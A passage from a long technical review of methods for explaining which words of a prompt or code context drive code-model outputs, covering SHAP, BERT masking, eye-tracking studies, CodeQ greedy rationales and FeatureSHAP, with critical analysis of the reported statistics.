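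GPT-4 has the lowest score under BERT masking but the highest, by a small margin, under SHAP. Kou and colleagues suggest that very large models may have developed a different reasoning strategy from that of programmers. The SHAP scores don't support this idea, and the low score under BERT masking may have more to do with the method. GPT-4 may often work out a replaced word from the rest of the description and write much the same program. Many words would then have similar scores, so the choice of the top five would be nearly arbitrary.

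The method used to measure a model's attention often made more difference than the choice of model. For CodeGen at K = 5, alpha ranged from −0.17 with first-layer attention weights to 0.29 with BERT masking, and the two methods cannot both be accurate about how the model handled the same tasks. No method was clearly best even on agreement with people. Averaged over the five smaller models, BERT masking had the highest F1 at every K, but Input×Gradient had a higher alpha than BERT masking at K = 10 (0.31 against 0.26) and at K = 20.

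### Whether missed words explain wrong programs

CodeGen and GPT-4 together produced 920 wrong programs. Two authors examined a random sample of 211 and judged that the BERT masking scores could explain the error in 57 of them (27 per cent). They sorted these 57 cases into five patterns.

| Attention pattern | Wrong programs |
|---|---|
| Little attention to an important condition | 6 |
| Little attention to a descriptive word, such as "largest" | 13 |
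| Little attention to the operation, such as "count" | 6 |
| Little attention to a data type | 7 |
| Attention to the right word, but the wrong code for it | 25 |

One task was to match a string with an "a" followed by zero or more "b"s. CodeGen wrote a program that requires at least one "b", and none of the highest-scoring tokens came from the phrase "followed by zero or more". Another task was to find the nth Bell number, a quantity from combinatorics. The word "bell" had a high score, but CodeGen wrote a program that computes factorials.

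The Bell number error looks like a gap in knowledge, since the model responded to the crucial word. Without the 25 errors of this kind, missed words could account for 32 of the 211 errors, or 15 per cent. The overall figure of 27 per cent also combines very different results for the two models, as the patterns fitted 54 of CodeGen's 172 errors but only 3 of GPT-4's 39.

Even the 32 cases are weak evidence, because Kou and colleagues did not look for the same patterns in correct programs. At K = 5, BERT masking found only 43 per cent of the marked words for CodeGen, so many correct programs probably also had low scores for an important word. If low scores are just as common in correct programs, they do not explain the errors. A direct test would be to reword the low-scoring phrase and see whether the model then writes a correct program.

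In *How Do LLMs Read Bug Reports?*, Ehsani, Manotas and colleagues (2026) compared successful repairs with failed ones. They gave models a faulty function and a bug report, removed parts of the report, and measured how much the repair changed. Four experienced developers rated the importance of every section in 100 of the reports, 25 each, and quoted key phrases. Qwen3-32B, an open model, repaired 41 per cent of the full set of 319 bugs. The average correlation between the developers' ratings and this model's attention to each section was 0.60 for successful repairs and 0.34 for failed ones.

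A broader analysis of the 319 bugs included Claude Sonnet 4, which repaired 65 per cent of them, and gpt-oss-20b. For all three models, successful repairs depended more on the description of the bug, while failed ones tended to depend more on details such as version numbers.

Ehsani and colleagues conclude that misallocated attention is a key factor in failed repairs. Their evidence is consistent with this but only correlational. A clearly written report may draw both the model's and developers' attention to the important section and also make the bug easier to fix. The researchers accounted for bug difficulty when they compared concentrated with widely spread attention, but not when they compared the model with developers. They also had the model write repairs with parts of the report missing, but they measured how much the repairs changed, not whether removing a distracting section led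 to a correct repair.

Qwen3-32B and the developer agreed little on which phrases mattered, even when the repair worked. F1 for the top 20 phrases was 0.19 in successful repairs and 0.08 in failed ones. The model could therefore fix a bug while relying largely on phrases that the developer had not singled out.

### What 22 students thought of the highlights

Kou and colleagues also asked 22 students, with an average of 5.6 years of programming experience, to rate SHAP, Input×Gradient and attention weights. The students saw eight task descriptions and the programs CodeGen wrote for them. For each description, they also saw each method's ten highest-scoring tokens, without the method's name. They rated their agreement with three statements on a scale from 1 to 7.

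The first statement was that the highlighted words matched what the student had paid attention to, which measures agreement with human judgement. SHAP scored 5.13, Input×Gradient 4.59 and attention weights 3.62. Another statement was that the highlighting explained why the model had succeeded or failed. SHAP again scored highest, 0.59 points above Input×Gradient and 1.26 above attention weights. The students could not independently check which words had influenced the model, so this rating measures how well the highlighting seemed to explain the result, not its faithfulness.

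The last statement, that the student would like to see such highlighting in real work, measured preference. The average ratings were 5.04 for SHAP, 4.56 for Input×Gradient and 3.48 for attention weights. Kou and colleagues suggest that researchers may want to use perturbation methods by default to explain code generation. The ratings support this if the aim is to please users, but the students did no task that could show whether the highlights helped them.

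The students felt that SHAP matched their own attention better than Input×Gradient did, but over the full set of tasks, Input×Gradient matched the labellers' marks for CodeGen much better than SHAP did (0.31 against 0.17 at K = 10). The eight tasks may have been unusual, or the students may have valued different words than the two labellers did. People may also find a set of highlights sensible after reading a program even if they would not have chosen those words beforehand.

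After seeing the explanations, 14 of the 22 students still said they lacked trust in the model. Several wanted to know which part of the description had led to each part of the code, but a single set of highlighted words cannot show this.

### What programmers look at

Asking people to mark words takes a lot of work. The labelling by Kou and colleagues took 192 hours. Eye tracking records where people look as they read. Researchers mostly count fixations, moments when the eye rests on one spot for a tenth of a second or more, and add up how long they last. The studies below tracked people reading code, whereas the labelling used English task descriptions.

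Paltenghi, Pandita and colleagues (2022), in *Follow-up Attention*, recorded 25 developers in 92 sessions as they answered questions about Python, C++ and C# programs, such as what could happen if a certain function call were missing. They gave three models the same questions and compared the models' attention weights with the time developers had spent looking at each part of the file. The rank correlation was about 0.23 for CodeGen (the 16-billion-parameter version), 0.20 for InCoder and 0.04 for GPT-J. They attribute the difference to training, since GPT-J had learned mainly from ordinary text.

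Paltenghi and colleagues also tried to predict where a developer would look next. Their "follow-up attention" method links two tokens if similar sets of tokens attend to the first in one layer and to the second in the next. The method's three highest-ranked lines overlapped by 47 per cent with the three that a developer was most likely to look at next. Predictions based on another developer's session overlapped by 42.3 per cent. The 47 per cent figure measures the overlap between two lists of three lines, although Paltenghi and colleagues describe it as the accuracy of predicting the next line. The method may be useful for recommending code to read, whether or not the attention weights explain the model's answer.

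In *Do Machines and Humans Focus on Similar Code?*, Li, McMillan and colleagues (2024) found little evidence that they do. They used eye-tracking data from 27 programmers who had written summaries of 68 Java methods, and computed SHAP scores for GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and other models on the same task. For any pairing of a gaze measure with a model, at most 22 per cent of the methods showed a statistically significant correlation. Some of these correlations were positive and others negative, with many near 0.5 or −0.5. The models did agree with each other on most of the code.

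A model can reproduce gaze better if researchers train it to. In *Predicting Human Visual Attention on Words in Source Code*, Su and McMillan (2026) fine-tuned a 350-million-parameter model to match its attention weights to the share of time people spent looking at each word. The input included the words people had looked at, so the model mainly had to predict how long they looked. Su and McMillan tested it on three sets of recordings and also measured how well each person's gaze matched the others'.

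| Task in the recordings | Correlation of model with people | Correlation of people with each other |
|---|---|---|
| Describing Java code, with the whole project available | 0.45 | 0.38 |
| Finding memory bugs in C programs | 0.25 | 0.21 |
| Describing single Java functions | 0.48 | 0.53 |

In two of the three sets, the model matched people better than they matched each other. This can happen because a model can learn the average pattern, while each person departs from it in their own way. The result shows that gaze on code is partly predictable, but it is not evidence that an ordinary code model attends to code as people do, because this one was trained to do so.

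### Why the studies disagree

Paltenghi and colleagues, who reported a positive result, and Li and colleagues, who reported a negative one, used different tasks and research methods. A question about a missing function call directs developers and models to the same few lines, whereas people can read a method in many different ways and still summarize it well. In Su and McMillan's figures, people agree with each other less in some settings than in others, although the bug-finding recordings also used a different programming language. A correlation of 0.23 would be respectable if people correlated with each other at only 0.2, but poor if they correlated at 0.5.

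The methods also measure different things. Attention weights follow names and structure that also guide a reader's eye, while SHAP scores depend on changes in the output. Gaze partly reflects effort, so a programmer may look for a long time at a confusing expression that has no effect on the summary, and only briefly at a comment that decides it. Li and colleagues found that the models relied more than people on comments, return values and literal values, and less on method calls.

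None of these studies ran both methods on the same models and tasks, so it is unknown how much of the difference comes from each. Li and colleagues note that the answer depends heavily on the task and on how researchers measure a model's focus.

### Whether disagreement points to a defect

If a model relies on different words in its input than a programmer would, a faithful explanation of the model should show that difference. Low agreement with programmers is therefore not evidence against an explanation method unless there is separate evidence that the model works as people do.

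The study by Kou and colleagues has this difficulty. It concludes that models do not attend to the words programmers attend to, but recommends BERT masking because its scores agree best with programmers. If the conclusion is right, that agreement does not justify the recommendation, since the most human-looking scores could be the least accurate. The study did not test any of the twelve methods for faithfulness. Ehsani and colleagues later used the same argument, giving agreement with human reasoning as one reason for choosing a perturbation method.

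Agreement can also be low because the explanation method misrepresents the model, or because the programmers left equally useful words unmarked. Suppose a programmer marks "largest" and "even" in the sentence above the function name `largest_even`. A model that relies on the function name instead has no overlap with those marks, yet its program is correct. A model that responds only to "return" and "list" gets the same agreement score, although it has a serious fault. Changing "even" to "odd" in both the sentence and the function name, and checking whether the program changes to match, would distinguish the two models without any human marks.

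Evidence is mixed on whether agreement between models and programmers goes with good output. The repair study found that it did. Paltenghi and colleagues found higher agreement when the developer and the model were both right than when both were wrong, but only for InCoder, not for CodeGen or GPT-J. GPT-J had near-zero agreement with developers, yet its answers were correct or partly correct in 36.3 per cent of cases, close to CodeGen's 39.3 per cent. Li and colleagues found no significant relation between agreement and the accuracy, completeness, conciseness or readability of the summaries, though they had too few cases to rule out a modest one.

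Disagreement between a model and programmers is thus a reason to examine the model more closely, and perhaps a stronger reason in bug repair than in summarization, but it is not by itself evidence of an error. The same caution applies to tests of CodeQ, a method for summarizing how a model tends to behave over thousands of predictions, which also found low overlap with the tokens that people chose.

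### When agreement is worth having

Kou and colleagues reply that a model that processes prompts differently from people may still be bad for programmers, who will find it harder to interpret and trust. This is a fair point about models, since someone who writes "zero or more" needs the model to take account of the phrase, and a model that reliably did so would be easier to work with. The point doesn't apply to explanation methods. If a method is chosen because its highlights resemble people's, it may mark "zero or more" even when the phrase had no effect on the model's output.

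If a method is faithful, developers could benefit from comparing its highlights with their own reading. A developer who sees that an essential condition had no influence on the program knows to test that condition first. It is still unknown whether such highlights help developers find more faults, since neither Kou and colleagues nor the eye-tracking studies tested this.

Human attention may also help in training models. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *EyeMulator*, used recordings of 27 programmers to estimate how often people look at each type of code element, such as variable declarations or loops. They gave the elements that attract more attention a greater weight in training. They tested six models of 1 to 3 billion parameters on code completion, translation from Java to C#, and summarization, with small and large amounts of training data. Scores improved in all 36 combinations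 of model, task and amount of data. In translation with little data, Llama 3.2's exact matches rose from 38.3 to 42.0 per cent. *EyeLayer* (2026) reports similar improvements in summarization for five models.

The 36 improvements come from selected runs, which may make the method look more reliable than it is. Zhang and colleagues also tried random weights as a check. In translation, these did much worse than the weights from eye tracking, with DeepSeek-Coder scoring 52.4 per cent rather than 65.7. In code completion with Llama 3.2, random weights produced most of the gain, raising accuracy from 81.9 per cent with ordinary training to 84.4, compared with 85.1 for the full method.

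The training hardly changed the distribution of Llama 3.2's attention weights, with differences below 0.001 on all three measures. Training on human attention data can therefore improve a model's output without making its attention noticeably more human, so a better score after such training does not show that the model now processes code as programmers do.

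## Summarising a model's habits over thousands of predictions

People who choose or retrain a code model need a global explanation, one that describes the model's habits across many outputs. *Enabling Global, Human-Centered Explanations for LLMs* (Khati, Rodriguez-Cardenas and colleagues, ICSE 2026) presents CodeQ, a method for producing such explanations. CodeQ finds a rationale for each token the model generates, assigns the tokens in that rationale to categories such as "indentation" or "loop", and combines the results over thousands of programs.

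Khati and colleagues report that a small code model consistently relies more on shallow cues such as indentation than on the program's logic. Whether the evidence supports this conclusion depends on how CodeQ finds the rationales and what their counts are compared with.

### Finding the tokens behind one prediction

CodeQ uses greedy rationalization, a procedure that Vafa, Deng and colleagues (2021), in *Rationales for Sequential Predictions*, developed for ordinary text. The aim is to find the smallest set of earlier tokens from which the model would still predict the same next token. Nobody can check every set, since a context of 50 tokens has about 10¹⁵ of them, so the procedure builds one set a token at a time. Let y be the token to explain and S the set so far. Each step is:

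S ← S ∪ {k*}, where k* is the unused token k that gives the highest p(y | S ∪ {k})

The procedure starts with S empty. At each step, it tests every earlier token and adds to S the one that makes y most probable. It stops when y becomes the model's most likely next token.

In an example from Vafa and colleagues, the model has predicted "bark" and the set so far contains only "dogs". The procedure tries adding each of the other words:

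| Word added to "dogs" | Probability of "bark" |
|---|---|
| loud | 0.41 |
| hungry | 0.13 |
| the | 0.04 |
| and | 0.03 |

The search adds "loud" to the set. If "bark" is now the model's top prediction, the rationale is "loud" and "dogs". Otherwise, the search continues for a third word.

Taking the best token at each step produces a set that is close to the smallest possible, though not always the smallest. Vafa and colleagues tested the procedure on GPT-2 Large, an OpenAI model with 774 million parameters. On 40 prompts where they could also search exhaustively, the greedy rationales were on average 1.2 times as long as the shortest possible ones. In another test, they inserted an irrelevant sentence into each prompt. The greedy rationale avoided that sentence completely in 43 per cent of cases, compared with 13 per cent for the best of six methods based on gradients or attention weights.

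### Faithfulness to an altered model

A finished rationale is always sufficient, because the procedure stops only when the chosen tokens produce the same prediction as the full context. This is an advantage over highlighting that nobody has checked against the model, but it guarantees only that the predicted token remains the top choice. The token's probability could still fall from 0.95 with the full context to 0.30 with the rationale alone.

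Sufficiency also does not show that the other tokens were unimportant. If a description and a function name carry the same information, the procedure may select the name and stop, making the description look unused. In a summary of thousands of predictions, this could hide a whole category of tokens. If names usually scored slightly higher than comments, comments would rarely appear in the counts, even if the model could have predicted equally well from them.

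The procedure can also be criticised for using unnatural inputs, because it feeds the model scattered fragments of text. Vafa and colleagues found that this was a problem for GPT-2. When the model was given only the word "the", anywhere but at the start of a text, its top prediction for the next word was "the" again. They then trained the model further on texts with words missing, which led it to make sensible predictions from fragments. Khati and colleagues did the same with their Python model, training it for 60,000 steps with a word dropout rate of 0.5.

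This largely answers the objection, but the rationales now describe the retrained model. Vafa and colleagues found that the extra training did not harm GPT-2's predictions on complete texts, which is some reason to think the two versions are similar. But on the prompts with an irrelevant sentence, the average greedy rationale shrank from 13.1 tokens to 7.1 after the extra training. These figures do not show whether the retrained model relies on fewer words or the original predicts poorly when words are missing.

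For CodeQ, there is less evidence that the two versions are alike. SEMERU's *Compatibilized CodeParrot (small)*, the research group's page for the retrained model, lists the same benchmark scores and training settings as Hugging Face's *CodeParrot (small)*, the page for the original. The group probably copied the scores rather than testing the model again. Researchers could easily compare the versions by giving both the same complete prompts and counting how often they choose the same next token. If the two often disagreed, one could not be used to explain the other. Close agreement would be reassuring but not conclusive, since two models can reach the same output in different ways.

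### From tokens to categories

To find a model's habits from its rationales, CodeQ first assigns each token a category. A parser turns the program into a syntax tree, which shows how its parts nest, for example a condition inside an `if` statement inside a function. Each token's position in the tree determines its category, such as "conditional", "loop" or "operator". Words in comments, strings and names get a grammatical category instead, such as "noun" or "pronoun". The project's code repository, WM-SEMERU's *Why is Accuracy Not Enough for Interpretability?*, also describes a coarser level that separates only natural language from programming language.

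For one program, the rationales form a table with the earlier tokens along one side and the predicted tokens along the other. Each cell holds an estimated probability linking an earlier token to a predicted one. CodeQ merges rows and columns of the same category, then combines the tables from many programs using a summary such as the average or median. A cell in the final table might show how strongly loops in the context are linked to return statements in the output.

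Khati and colleagues applied this to codeparrot-small, a model with 110 million parameters, completing Python functions. They used 100 prompts in each of four formats:

- an unfinished function
- an English description with an unfinished function
- a description with the function's first line
- a description alone

Sampling each of the 400 prompts 30 times produced 12,000 programs. Because these programs share prompts, they are weaker evidence about Python code in general than 12,000 programs from separate tasks would be.

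The model is very weak. According to Hugging Face, it solves 3.8 per cent of HumanEval problems at the first attempt. Its habits may have little in common with those of the models behind the coding agents of late 2026.

The second model was BART-large, which wrote tests for Java methods. For this model, the categories describe where in the file a token came from, such as the method under test, the constructors or the fields of the class. The tables in the repository show that the method under test was a prominent source of rationales, while fields affected only declarations and blocks of code. This is roughly what one would hope for from a model that writes tests.

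### Whether the model prefers indentation to logic

In an earlier version of the paper, the most frequent categories in codeparrot-small's rationales included indentation, punctuation, expressions, statements, identifiers, nouns and "errors". Khati and colleagues contrast such cues with conditionals, Boolean values and assertions, which they consider more meaningful. They suggest the model may be prone to "overinterpretation", meaning that it relies on tokens that carry no real information about the task.

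A raw count cannot establish this, because some categories have far more tokens than others. Nearly every line in the body of a Python function starts with indentation, whereas many functions contain no conditional. Suppose the context contains 300 indentation tokens and 20 conditional tokens, and the rationales contain 24 and 6 of them respectively. The rationales contain four times as many indentation tokens as conditional tokens, but that is only 8 per cent of the available indentation, compared with 30 per cent of the conditionals. The model was therefore nearly four times as likely to draw on a given conditional token as on a given indentation token.

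Researchers should therefore divide the counts by the number of tokens available in each category, or compare them with random sets of the same number of tokens, as Basu and Chakraborty did for single explanations. Otherwise, the ranking may mostly reflect how common each category is in Python code.

The method may also favour common tokens. In practice, Vafa and colleagues begin each rationale with the token just before the predicted one, because most models compute the next token from that position. Khati and colleagues describe starting from an empty set, but if their program also starts with the preceding token, the first word of every indented line will have indentation in its rationale, whether or not the model needed it.

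Sampling could have a similar effect. The stopping rule is certain to work only if the predicted token was the model's top choice given the whole context, and a sampled program can include tokens that were not. For those tokens, the rationale could grow to include the whole context, and the counts would then show only what the context contained.

Some of the category labels are also misleading. The parser expects code, so it labels an English description of the task as an error. A high count of "errors" could therefore mean that the model was using the description, as it should. Khati and colleagues repeated the analysis treating descriptions as natural language, and report that the distribution of categories hardly changed. They also count expressions among the meaningless cues, although one such as `n % 2 == 0` may contain the whole logic of a function.

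In the earlier version, the categories that appeared most often had slightly lower scores than the rare ones, so frequency does not indicate strength. The upper quartile, the value that a quarter of the scores exceed, was 0.05 for frequent categories and 0.064 for rare ones, and the maximums were 0.079 and 0.144. These figures are uncertain because the same analysis puts most scores for one rare category, English particles, at around 0.2 for one prompt format, which is above the stated maximum of 0.144. The two figures may summarize the data in different ways.

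Khati and colleagues also conclude that the model shifts towards natural-language cues as the prompt changes. This would be useful to know, but it needs the same correction, because a prompt with an English description contains more English words to choose from.

Another difficulty is that much of any program is routine. After a colon at the end of a line, the model has to write indentation, and it can predict a closing bracket from the opening one. Rationales for such tokens will consist of punctuation and layout. A fault may be a single wrong token, such as `<` where the program needed `<=`, but an overall count gives that token no more weight than a bracket. The tables that separate the predicted tokens by category are more informative. They show that predictions of operators and return statements drew on a wide range of categories, both those that Khati and colleagues consider meaningful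 and those they do not.

### What the fall in entropy shows

Khati and colleagues argue that the categories bring out a clear signal in noisy data, and their main evidence is entropy. Entropy measures how unpredictable an outcome is, in bits:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of outcome i. Entropy is 0 if one outcome always occurs and reaches its maximum, log₂ n, if n outcomes are equally likely. The entropy of the rationales was about 18 to 21 bits for tokens and about 9.9 bits for categories. Khati and colleagues describe this as a reduction of over 50 per cent, but the reduction from 18 bits is only 45 per cent.

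Merging outcomes can never raise entropy, so the reduction is not evidence that the categories are good. Two separate outcomes with shares p and q contribute −p log₂ p − q log₂ q to the entropy. Merged, they contribute −(p + q) log₂(p + q), which equals −p log₂(p + q) − q log₂(p + q). Since p + q is at least as large as either share, neither term can be larger than before.

Four equally likely tokens, say `if`, `else`, `(` and `)`, have an entropy of 2 bits. Grouping the keywords together and the brackets together reduces it to 1 bit. Pairing `if` with `(` and `else` with `)` also reduces it to 1 bit, though these pairs make no sense as syntax. Putting all four tokens in one group reduces it to 0, the best possible score, even though this grouping gives the reader no information.

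A fair test would compare the real categories with random ones, keeping the number of categories and the share of each the same. If each outcome is a single category, this test is uninformative, because entropy depends only on the shares and will be exactly the same for both groupings. If each outcome is a pair, such as "loop in the context, return statement in the output", the real categories could have lower entropy. Particular kinds of context might go with particular kinds of output, and random groups would mostly blur that pattern. Lower entropy would be good evidence that the categories capture something about the model.

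The reported figures do not fit the simplest readings of what the outcomes are. An entropy of 9.9 bits needs at least about 955 outcomes, since 2^9.9 is about 955. The paper discusses about two dozen categories, and even thirty could give at most 4.9 bits. The outcomes could instead be pairs of categories. Thirty-one categories make 961 pairs, but these would reach 9.9 bits only if almost all of them were equally common. The table would then have practically no pattern, the opposite of what Khati and colleagues want to show. With many more categories, an entropy of 9.9 bits could be compatible with a real pattern.

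The same question applies to the token figures. Hugging Face's *codeparrot-small-multi / config.json*, the settings file of a closely related model, lists a vocabulary of 32,768 tokens, which limits the entropy to 15 bits. If codeparrot-small has a vocabulary of similar size, the figures of 18 to 21 bits must be based on something other than distinct tokens, such as pairs of tokens or every separate occurrence of a token. If occurrences were counted, the entropy mainly reflects how much data the researchers collected. Between 262,000 and 2.1 million equally weighted occurrences would give 18 to 21 bits, and 3,000 programs could easily supply the lower number. None of the seven analysis notebooks that WM-SEMERU lists mentions entropy in its title.

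Khati and colleagues also support the categories with median scores, which were below 0.012 for single tokens and about 0.07 for categories. They describe this as a sixfold increase in signal strength, but it may be another effect of merging. If CodeQ adds up the scores of the tokens in a category, six scores of 0.012 come to about 0.07 even if the tokens have nothing in common. Random categories would be a suitable control here too.

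### What practitioners made of the explanations

Khati and colleagues also surveyed people who use language models for code. They approached 86 people in their professional networks and received 43 responses, six of which they discarded as incomplete or poor. Of the remaining 37 participants, 61 per cent were developers and 39 per cent were researchers.

All participants saw the same ten examples, five of Python completion and five of Java tests. Each set of five included programs with errors and at least one correct program. For each example, participants first marked the tokens they thought had produced a particular part of the output and judged whether the code was correct. They then saw CodeQ's diagrams and rated them.

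| Participants who mostly agreed that | Python completion | Java tests |
|---|---|---|
| the explanation was informative | 78% | 79% |
| the diagram was easy to read | 52% | 59% |
| the explanation was reliable | 54% | 68% |

In the survey, 89 per cent of participants said CodeQ would be useful for fine-tuning a model and 84 per cent for interpreting its output. Debugging a model had the least support, at 56 per cent, with 22 per cent disagreeing. The participants were people the researchers knew or could reach through colleagues, and they gave opinions about possible uses without fine-tuning or debugging anything. Their ratings of reliability are especially hard to interpret because the survey did not explain how CodeQ works, so they could only judge whether the result looked right.

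The overlap (Jaccard similarity) between the participants' marks and CodeQ's rationales was 0.074 for Python completion and 0.306 for Java tests. If a person and CodeQ each picked seven tokens, they would share about one at 0.074 and three or four at 0.306. Khati and colleagues conclude that the model's reasoning differs significantly from that of developers. They state that this conclusion assumes the rationales are accurate, so the survey cannot be used as evidence of their accuracy.

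Part of the gap may come from the length of the rationales. Vafa and colleagues made a similar comparison on 107 English passages. One person ranked the words in order of importance, and a second person saw them one at a time until they could guess the last word of the passage. The second person needed 6 words on average, while the greedy rationales contained 17.9 tokens. Even if the rationales had included every one of those words, the similarity would have been only about one third, and it was 0.25. A score of 0.074 is low, but it is hard to say how low without knowing the length of the rationales and the overlap expected by chance.

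The examples also matter, because when the code is wrong, participants have to guess what misled the model, which is harder than saying what a good programmer would have used. For Python completion, participants marked almost entirely different tokens from those in the rationales, yet 53.6 per cent agreed with the rationales after seeing them. Asking people whether they accept an explanation evidently gives a very different result from asking them to produce one.

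Khati and colleagues plan to turn CodeQ into a code editor extension. When a developer points at a suggestion, the extension might warn that a variable name such as `filter_and_return_odds` had strongly influenced the code, and recommend a clearer description. The method would then explain a single output rather than a model's overall habits, which would make its usefulness easier to test. The survey already included most of such a test, because participants judged whether each program was correct before they saw the explanation. Asking them again afterwards, and comparing them with a group that looked at the code twice without an explanation, would have shown whether CodeQ helped them find the errors.

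## Scoring the parts of a prompt with Shapley values

A request for code usually contains several requirements, such as what the function should do, which library it should use and what it should return for empty input. A developer may want to know which of these shaped the generated code. In *Toward Explaining Large Language Models in Software Engineering Tasks*, Vitale, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) present FeatureSHAP, which divides the credit for one output among the parts of the prompt. FeatureSHAP needs only the model's output, not the token probabilities that CodeQ requires, so it also works on commercial models.

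According to Vitale and colleagues, a very low score for a requirement can mean either that the model ignored it, in which case the code may be wrong, or that the model met it without needing to be told. If the scores are faithful, either would be useful to know.

### How the Shapley value divides credit

In 1953 Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to divide a payoff among players who earned it together. In FeatureSHAP, the players are the parts of the prompt. The payoff v(S) is how closely the program written from the parts in S resembles the program written from the whole prompt, on a scale from 0 to 1. The Shapley value of part i is the average amount by which adding that part raises the similarity:

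φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here n is the number of parts, |S| is the number of parts in S, and the sum runs over every set S that leaves out part i. The second bracket is the gain from adding part i to S. The first bracket is a weight equal to the chance that exactly the parts in S come before part i when all the parts are put in random order.

Suppose a prompt has two parts: A, "return the vowels in the text", and B, "treat capitals and small letters alike". The similarity is 0.5 with A alone, 0.2 with B alone, 1 with both and 0 with neither.

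| Order of arrival | Credit to A | Credit to B |
|---|---|---|
| A, then B | 0.5 | 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 |
| B, then A | 1 − 0.2 = 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Average | 0.65 | 0.35 |

The scores add up to 1, which is the similarity for the whole prompt. *llmSHAP* (Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik, 2025) lists this among the properties that make Shapley values attractive. Two others are that parts with equal contributions get equal scores, and that a part that never changes the output gets 0.

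These guarantees assume that a model always gives the same output for the same input. Language models often choose tokens partly at random, and Naudot and colleagues show that the scores may then no longer sum to the correct total. Storing each output and reusing it solves this, but makes the model look more consistent than it is. Vitale and colleagues instead had the models always choose the most likely token.

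*TokenSHAP* (Horovicz and Goldshmidt, 2024) applies Shapley values to language models by treating each token or word of the prompt as a player. The number of combinations makes this difficult, because n parts have 2ⁿ subsets and each subset requires a new output from the model. A 200-token prompt has about 10⁶⁰ subsets, but dividing it into eight larger parts reduces the number to 256.

### Splitting the prompt and comparing the programs

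FeatureSHAP begins by splitting the prompt into phrases or sentences. Vitale and colleagues call these "features", a term also used for the unrelated patterns inside a network. For code generation, GPT-4.1-mini splits the prompt, guided by three worked examples. It must copy the text exactly, and the program checks that the pieces join to form the original prompt. For code summarization, a parser splits the function into its first line and its top-level statements.

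Vitale, Nguyen-Nguyen and colleagues tested the splitter in the journal version of their paper, but not in the preprint of the same title (2025). They ran it ten times on each prompt in BigCodeBench, a collection of 1,140 Python tasks, and recorded how often the most common split appeared. On average it appeared in 86 per cent of runs. The median was 100 per cent, so the splitter divided at least half the prompts the same way every time. For the least stable prompts, no split appeared more than twice.

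To check the quality of the splits, one of the researchers split 400 prompts by hand. The comparison used Pk, which measures how often two splits differ on whether a pair of tokens a fixed distance apart belongs to the same part. GPT-4.1-mini's splits differed from the researcher's on 12.1 per cent of pairs, compared with 25.9 per cent for a simple rule that cuts at the end of each sentence. A stricter measure gave 12.8 and 28.1 per cent.

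This is good agreement, but with only one person, and others might split the prompts differently. Some of the parts are also odd. A worked example given to the splitter treats "Note that:" and "The function should output with:" as separate parts, although neither contains a requirement. Vitale and colleagues acknowledge that a different split can change the scores, but they did not measure by how much.

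After the split, FeatureSHAP deletes parts of the prompt and has the model write the program again. Deleting a whole sentence usually leaves readable English, so the objection to unnatural inputs is weaker than it is for deleting single tokens. It still applies when the splitter cuts a sentence in two.

FeatureSHAP compares the new program with the original using CodeBLEU, which combines the overlap of short token sequences, the similarity of the two syntax trees and the similarity of how data moves between variables. For summaries, it uses BERTScore, which compares the meanings of words. Vitale and colleagues chose not to check whether each program passes its tests, because both may fail and the comparison would then show no difference.

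CodeBLEU measures how similar two pieces of code are, not whether they behave the same way. Changing `n % 2 == 0` to `n % 2 == 1` alters one character but makes a program return odd numbers instead of even ones. Rewriting a loop as a one-line expression alters most of the text but may not affect the result. The preprint by Vitale and colleagues notes that CodeBLEU may not fully capture whether programs behave alike. The journal version drops this remark and mentions only that other measures might give different scores. An alternative would be to run both programs on the same inputs and count how often their results match, which would work even if both programs were wrong.

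### Deleting one part at a time

Like TokenSHAP, FeatureSHAP always tests the prompts that lack exactly one part, and it can add a random sample of other combinations. Vitale and colleagues set the size of that sample to zero in their experiments, so FeatureSHAP did not compute full Shapley values. For code generation, it tested seven altered prompts on average, or about one for each part.

Deleting one part at a time takes little computation, but it scores overlapping parts badly. If a description and a function name are each enough to produce the same program, deleting either one changes nothing, so both score 0. Their Shapley values would be 0.5 each, because the part added first gets all the credit and each part comes first in half of the orderings. Naudot and colleagues describe the opposite case, where two parts have an effect only when both are present. Single deletions then give each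 part a score of 1, so the scores add up to 2 instead of 1.

Two studies, neither of which used code, compared single deletions with full Shapley values. Naudot and colleagues gave GPT-4.1-mini lists of four to ten symptoms and asked for a diagnosis. They found that agreement between the two methods varied considerably with the number of symptoms. Horovicz and Goldshmidt found fairly stable agreement for TokenSHAP, and better agreement when the method also tried at least 40 per cent of the other combinations.

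The savings over TokenSHAP are large. The journal version reports these averages for explaining one output of GPT-4.1-nano, a small OpenAI model:

| Task and method | Altered prompts, all models | Time | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code generation, FeatureSHAP | 7 | 15 seconds | $0.002 |
| Code generation, TokenSHAP | 142 | 51 seconds | $0.015 |
| Summarization, FeatureSHAP | 5 | 1.5 to 3.4 seconds (all models) | under $0.0002 |
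| Summarization, TokenSHAP | over 120 | 9 to 28 seconds (all models) | $0.005 |

A typical prompt with seven parts has 128 subsets of parts, fewer than the 142 prompts that TokenSHAP used. Researchers could therefore compute its exact Shapley values with roughly as much computation as TokenSHAP. For a prompt with 12 parts, they would need 4,096 outputs.

### Inserting a sentence that makes no difference

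To test faithfulness, Vitale and colleagues inserted an irrelevant sentence, such as one about zebras finding their way through caves by sonar, at a random place in each prompt. They kept only the cases in which the model's output stayed exactly the same, then measured the share of credit each method gave to the inserted sentence. That share would ideally be 0.

The idea of inserting random words comes from Horovicz and Goldshmidt, who added them to general prompts without checking whether the output changed. In their test, TokenSHAP scored the original words 0.033 higher on average than the inserted ones. Random scores produced a gap of 0.017, although one would expect almost none. Requiring an identical output improved the test, because even nonsense can affect a model.

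The models were GPT-4.1-nano and three versions of the open Qwen2.5-Coder family, with 3, 7 and 32 billion parameters. In a harder version of the test, the inserted text came from another task in the same collection, such as an instruction to implement binary search in a prompt about text processing. For this version, Vitale and colleagues added GPT-5-mini to the comparison. It was given the prompt and the program and guessed how important each part of the prompt had been. The table shows the average share of credit each method assigned to the inserted text in code generation.

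| Inserted text and model | FeatureSHAP | TokenSHAP | GPT-5-mini's guess | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nonsense, Qwen 3B | 0.011 | 0.044 | not tested | 0.168 |
| Nonsense, Qwen 7B | 0.021 | 0.047 | not tested | 0.161 |
| Nonsense, Qwen 32B | 0.010 | 0.054 | not tested | 0.167 |
| Nonsense, GPT-4.1-nano | 0.029 | 0.102 | not tested | 0.180 |
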